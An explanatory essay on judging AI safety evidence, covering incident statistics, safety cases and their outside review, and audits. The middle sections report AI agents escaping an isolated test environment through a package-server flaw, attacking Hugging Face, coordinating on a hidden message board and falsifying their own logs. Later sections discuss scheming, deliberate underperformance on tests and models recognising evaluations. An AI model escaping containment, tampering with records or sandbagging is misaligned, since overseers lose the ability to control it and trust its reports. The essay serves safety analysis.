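Waymo is unusual even among driverless car companies in reporting how many miles its cars drive. US rules require the companies to report crashes but not miles, which IIHS says makes it impossible to know how often the other companies' cars crash. If an incident database doesn't record how much a product is used, 50 reports could mean that the product is dangerous or just that many people use it.

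Such a database can still show what kinds of failure occur. Jang removed duplicates and irrelevant cases from 3,773 filings about automated cars, which left 2,450 incidents. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them. An engineer could use these patterns to decide what to investigate, but they don't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall than human drivers.

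The crash reports need careful interpretation. Operators write the descriptions, and in at least 20 of 112 crashes where an airbag had deployed, the description didn't mention it. The records also show that the automated car alone was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle in 159. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it is barely damaged. Using towing to measure severity would therefore make the crashes seem worse than they were.

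Records for general-purpose AI are usually poorer than this. There is no agreed unit of use comparable to a mile, since a session might be one question about spelling or a week of unsupervised programming. Published figures may cover only part of a system's use, as when Anthropic compared permission modes in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Harm can also be harder to detect than a car crash, which the car's sensors record. A chatbot's developer may never learn that someone followed its advice and became ill.

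A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose that an unsafe system has probability $c$ of causing a serious incident within a year, that someone notices and reports such an incident with probability $r$, and that a safe system causes none. The likelihood ratio of a year without reports is

$$\frac{P(\text{no report} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{no report} \mid \text{unsafe})} = \frac{1}{1-cr}$$

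If $c$ is 0.9, the ratio is 5.3 when people report nine incidents in ten, which is moderately good evidence, but only 1.1 when they report one in ten.

Looking for incidents raises $r$. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. A company could also audit a random sample of sessions. If careful reviewers found no serious harm in 3,000 of them, the rate of detectable serious harm would be below about one session in 1,000, regardless of what users reported.

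### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models ran in what OpenAI (2026) called a "highly isolated environment", where they could install software packages through an internal server but had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

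That one case was enough to refute the claim that the environment kept the agents off the internet, which no period without escapes could have proved. If 30,000 earlier runs had all stayed inside, the escape rate could still have been one in 10,000, and this test launched tens of thousands of agents. That estimate also assumes that runs are independent, but these agents shared what they learned. Once one of them found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others used it within hours.

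The break-in doesn't show that isolation is impossible. An environment with no connection to the package server would not have had this way out. But evidence that an environment is isolated has to come mainly from its design and from determined attempts to break out, because an environment with a way out looks the same as a sealed one until something finds it.

OpenAI took several days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. It found the evidence about its agents on 20 July. OpenAI also checked earlier records and found a few cases in other tests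 where models had used login details that people had left exposed online. Anyone who had taken the earlier lack of reports to mean that nothing had gone wrong would have been mistaken about both the attack and those tests.

### What the investigators added

OpenAI's first account said that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to the test. It then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion about the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they thought that it would reject answers obtained by cheating. (OpenAI had not switched on any such check.)

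A company that believed the first account might try to prevent another attack only by hiding the answers better, which would not have removed the main reason for this one.

The investigation also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been separate had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with earlier reports of one or two agents.

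The investigators could not answer these questions from the logs alone, partly because the agents had tampered with them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. The cases they found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. They compared the transcripts with messages on the board, and they read the agents' written reasoning to find out why the agents had joined. When the investigators reported that their first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI supplied about 1,000 more.

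OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove confidential material from their report, although they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators had six days on site and far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

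## Safety cases and outside review

A safety case is an argument that several pieces of evidence, taken together, are enough to show that an AI system is safe. Developers usually have to combine evidence this way. They may have clean test results, a safeguard that works in drills and the record of an older model, none of which is enough alone. The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in also had to combine several imperfect sources, because no single log showed what had happened.

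*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is how safe the system must be, and the scope is the conditions in which the case holds. The arguments break the objective down into claims that people can check, and the evidence supports those claims. A folder of good test results isn't a safety case, because it lacks an argument for why those results make the system safe enough. A list of recommended practices that the developer followed isn't one either. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

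### A claim and its defeaters

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to work on its software for the next six months. It claims that the chance of the agent permanently destroying customer records in that time is no more than 1 in 1,000. The argument has two sub-claims:

| | The agent can't reach the customer records | Staff can restore deleted records from backups |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Access settings, and a red team's failed attempts to get in | Regular drills in which staff restore test records |
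| Possible defeater | Someone left a working password in the code | One administrator account controls both the records and the backups |

A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would invalidate a step in the argument. The company can deal with the password by searching its code for passwords and cancelling any it finds. The shared account is a bigger problem because it could expose both the records and their backups. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent reaches the records and a 10 percent chance that restoring them from backup fails. If the two failures are independent, the chance of permanent loss is 1 in 1,000, which just meets the claim. If an agent that got into the account would also delete the backups, the chance is 1 in 100.

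Even an excellent red team and excellent drills could miss this, because neither examines the account. Someone is more likely to notice it if they have to write down why the two sub-claims together support the main claim.

### Two tests with the same weakness

Two pieces of evidence can share a weakness in the same way. Suppose that safe models always pass each of two tests and that unsafe models pass each one 10 percent of the time. A pass on either test has a likelihood ratio of 10, so passing both would have a ratio of 100 if the results were independent.

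But some unsafe models may pass because they recognise that someone is testing them, and a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other. Let $s$ be the share of unsafe models that recognise both tests and behave well in them, and let $q$ be the chance that any other unsafe model passes a given test. Then

$$P(\text{passes both} \mid \text{unsafe}) = s + (1-s)\,q^2$$

The table keeps the pass rate for a single test at 10 percent and changes only how much of it comes from recognition:

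| Unsafe models that recognise the tests | Ratio for passing both tests | Highest ratio from any number of such tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | No limit |
| 1% | 55 | 100 |
| 5% | 19 | 20 |
| 8% | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |

In the 8 percent row, the second test adds very little to the first, and a thousand more would add almost nothing. A check of the model's internals with a ratio of only 3 would raise the total from 12.4 to about 37, if recognising tests doesn't also help the model pass that check. Developers with limited time should therefore look for evidence that would fail for a different reason than the tests they already have.

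### Three arguments for advanced models

Safety cases for aircraft can draw on decades of accidents and measurements. For the most capable general-purpose AI models, Buhl and colleagues describe three main kinds of argument:

- *Inability*: the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried.
- *Safeguards*: the model might be capable of the harm, but effective measures would prevent it.
- *Restraint*: the model has the ability but won't use it to cause the harm.

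When Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper, developers' safety policies relied mostly on the argument that a model was unable to cause harm. That argument needs tests that draw out everything the model can do, and it fails once the model gains the ability. An argument from safeguards needs evidence about protections such as filters, isolation and human reviewers. The hardest argument to support is that a model would not cause harm even if it could, because a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims might behave well in every test. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

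In one sketch of a safety case, the risk is unacceptable if a model has a 1 in 10 million or greater chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can test this directly, because by the rule of three, it would take about 30 million years of use without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower. The sketch therefore replaces this limit with a list of dangerous capabilities that the model must not have, which testers can check. The developer then has to explain why a model without those capabilities would stay below the original limit.

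Companies' safety policies often don't explain why following them would be safe enough. A policy might require the company to add protections once a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking skill. Records can show that the company followed the policy, but a safety case also has to include reasons for thinking that models below that score are safe enough.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

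In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model couldn't cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in.
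2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the second step with tests of both abilities. This looks like a strong design, because the argument survives if either set of tests is wrong. Suppose a reviewer is 80 percent confident that the model lacks each ability. If the two doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 96 percent confident that it lacks at least one. But if the main doubt about both is that the model did badly on purpose, the figure stays at about 80 percent. Either figure also has to be multiplied by the reviewer's confidence in the first step. At 70 percent, the whole argument gives at most 67 percent confidence in the conclusion, although the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. (These percentages are only for illustration.)

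*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson recommends this technique to counter the developer's confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The reviewers first had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The case didn't define "severe harm", so they defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills at least 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. It was unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also any tools and long-term memory it might have. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Android,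 Chrome and Search. DeepMind also didn't indicate what would make the case expire, even though developers deliberately improve some of the abilities DeepMind says the model lacks, to make models more useful.

Next, the reviewers looked for ways to cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The update got through the ordinary checks on a system with privileged access to millions of machines, even though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers also cite Knight Capital, though its $460 million loss falls short of their own $1 billion threshold.

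Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone could get a harmful change through on purpose. But DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, and supported this with a short comparison to how companies have supervised their employees. One large counterexample considerably weakens that step of the argument.

The reviewers then asked how well the tests supported the second step. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks. The safety case needs the broader claim that the model lacked the ability in real use, and they found only weak support for that. They thought the main uncertainty was whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, so a more precise score would not have helped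 much.

They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate:

- *The tests can't bear the weight.* DeepMind didn't rule out that the model had underperformed deliberately. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the tests of stealth overlapped, so they provided less evidence than their number suggested. The reviewers argue that tests of behaviour alone can never justify a decision with such high stakes.
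- *Human oversight may not work as assumed.* DeepMind didn't describe the oversight in practical terms. An AI system can act faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Human reviewers also have the weaknesses that experiments on oversight have found.
- *Evidence about the product isn't enough.* Tests describe a model at one moment. Aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation, such as how it manages changes and responds to problems.

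The reviewers' strongest contribution was separating the narrow claims from the broad ones. They didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their findings aren't evidence that it was dangerous. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They praised its clear structure and its openness about what might defeat its argument, which gave them much more to criticise than a vaguer document would have.

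### A conclusion that was probably true

In May 2026 METR published a review of a different argument, in which Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6.

METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions was problematic. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar surveys. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which could add to the danger.

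METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports that it had done so.

The conclusion was therefore probably true, but Anthropic's report hadn't established it. This matters even if nothing went wrong, because the public record that persuaded METR didn't exist when Anthropic released the model and so couldn't have justified the release. And if Anthropic used the same argument for a much more capable successor, a correct conclusion about the earlier model would be little reason to believe the new one.

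METR had reached a similar verdict in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, which showed that they could overlook a real fault. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

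A lack of public reports is better evidence about research automation than about sabotage. If a model could do all the work in a scientific field, many of its users would have reason to say so, whereas a model that sabotaged something skilfully would try to hide it.

### What a staff survey can show

Employees see a model work on real problems, often for months, so their opinions are worth asking for. But an employee's answer is evidence about what the model can do only if the employee would probably have answered differently had the model been more capable.

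Suppose 98 percent of researchers would say an AI model can't do their job if that were true, and 70 percent would still say so if it were false, because they had never given the model a whole project. Each such answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and ten independent answers would have a combined ratio of about 29. But colleagues use the same tools and hear the same opinions, so their answers may not be independent, and in the worst case ten are no stronger evidence than one.

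Treating a missing answer as a "no" could matter a lot in a small survey. The person who left the question blank might be the only one who had seen the model finish a project alone, and one documented success would outweigh "no" answers from many colleagues who had never tried it.

Surveys are more useful for finding things to investigate. If a researcher reports that the model did a month's work unaided, the company can examine the work, check how much help the model had and give the model a similar project. METR recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and different framing. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that might give an earlier warning of progress in AI research. Anthropic could ask staff which tasks they handed to the model last week and check the answers against logs, instead of relying on their general impression of the model.

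### What reviewers get to see

METR could say more about Anthropic's evidence than the six reviewers could about DeepMind's, partly because Anthropic shared more with METR. For the sabotage review, METR received an unredacted version of the report along with other materials, and it described the redactions in the public version. The reviewers of the DeepMind case worked mainly from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information that a developer could have supplied, such as a description of the system and a list of ways it might cause harm.

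Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since it may help attackers or competitors. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that they at least say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. The public then has to trust the reviewers' judgement of the secret evidence. That is usually better than trusting the developer's, but it depends on how free the reviewers are to publish unwelcome findings.

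METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised versions of Anthropic's reports, and advised people to read the reviews of the originals. This practice is useful because if a developer quietly corrects a report after a reviewer finds mistakes, readers will see only the corrected version and may overestimate how careful the developer was.

Outside reviewers have biases of their own. A team that sets out to find faults in a long document will nearly always find some, so the number of faults is weak evidence about the system. Reviewers need to say which faults would change the decision. The DeepMind team tried to avoid groupthink by having members assess some questions individually before the group discussed them.

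The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months for a single round of comments, a small effort for a decision that might affect millions of people. The delay is a bigger problem. The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on the model card (the summary that a developer publishes with a model) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A review that late can't stop a release, though it can improve the next safety case. The reviewers thought closer contact with DeepMind would have let them send the case back early with a list of what was missing.

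### When a safety case becomes paperwork

British nuclear plants began using safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Regulators had trouble keeping detailed rules up to date with new technology, so they began to set goals and leave operators to show how they met them. Safety cases spread to railways and offshore oil platforms after fatal accidents in the 1980s, and to high-rise flats after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

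The best-known failure of a safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that many of the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise.

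Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, accept that this can happen but defend the method. They see a safety case as a way of thinking about risk throughout a project, which the document records. Done well, it makes the people who build and run a system find out whether they understand its dangers. They also acknowledge critics' point that little solid evidence shows safety cases prevent accidents, and say that industries have adopted the method mainly because it seems sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, though people who write them for a living may not be the best judges.

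Habli and colleagues also think that a case about a model should fit into a larger argument about the system that contains the model and the ethical trade-offs in using it. For example, the developers of a program that recommends sepsis treatment might penalise it in training for suggesting a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's pressure is already high. Only clinicians can say which such mistakes are dangerous, so the clinical and technical parts of the argument depend on each other.

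*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that safety cases for advanced AI usually come at the end of development, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that the tests found nothing seriously wrong. In aerospace, by contrast, the paper says an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design. No manufacturer would argue that an aircraft is safe just because it didn't crash in tests, and a test such as firing birds at an engine is one step among many.

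The Google training run described earlier shows why a model's history matters. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude from its reasoning that it rarely cheated. The training records would show that a misapplied penalty had discouraged it from mentioning its shortcuts.

Feakins and colleagues also found a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template has no argument for why those results would mean there was no risk, so reviewers have no reasoning to challenge. They can only accept or reject the tests, and the safety case adds little to an ordinary test report.

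Some researchers would rather do without safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they lead people to reason badly. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He has a point, because someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for support, as the Nimrod's engineers did. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers use safety cases to collect evidence about risks throughout development, so in their view Greenblatt is objecting to safety cases done badly.

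A company can check whether its safety case reviews have become a formality. It could plant a serious flaw in a draft safety case, such as a test that doesn't support the claim attached to it, and see whether reviewers object. If they approve 95 percent of sound cases and 80 percent of flawed ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it is very weak evidence that a case is sound. The company could also count how often a safety case has delayed a release or changed a design. If that has never happened, either every system was ready when first reviewed or the reviewers weren't checking carefully.

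### OpenAI's reviews

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents, known as safety cases, before any company continues a major training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

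In November, OpenAI described how it applies the idea. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, these reviews assess the model and its safeguards, and the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

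The safety argument changes when a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm by itself, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, on programs that block dangerous requests and on monitoring. The safety case therefore needs much better evidence than the earlier one did that the model won't misuse its access. The fact that a model never escaped from a sealed environment is weak evidence of how it will behave with legitimate access to the company's systems.

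OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail separately. The agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of their own records, so a monitor that relied on those records might have failed along with the isolation. After the escape in September, OpenAI added blocks to two layers that it describes as independent. A reviewer would want to see a test in which one of those layers is switched off.

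OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include secure on-site access, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules for publication. Working inside the company should solve much of the access problem that limited the review of DeepMind's case. It also makes the assessors more dependent on the company's goodwill, so the rules on disputes and publication will matter most when an assessor finds something serious.

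### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an agreement with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reflects its legal status, since the United States is still leaving the companies to regulate themselves. In December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

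| Due by the end of | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up in-house safety monitoring teams, take on outside auditors, and publish dated plans for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent board members check whether the company is keeping to the agreement |

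According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant partly to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. That is a sensible priority after the events of July, and the deadline improves on the original agreement, which had none.

But the timetable mostly commits the companies to setting up a process. A signed contract with an auditor is no evidence that a model is safe, because a company with an unsafe model could sign one just as easily. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also have little to check at first, since the companies hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company will write its own standards, so one with weak controls could pass an audit by setting weak standards.

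The terms of audit contracts will be more informative than the dates. For an audit to be useful evidence of safety, its contract would have to name the claim being checked, give the auditor access to unreleased models and incident records, and let the auditor publish a negative finding. It would also have to require a result before the company makes its decision. The reviewers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could not provide one in time.

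It also isn't settled who should count as an independent auditor. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks, and he called for mandatory national requirements. He also announced OpenAI's support for two bills that California's legislature had passed. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
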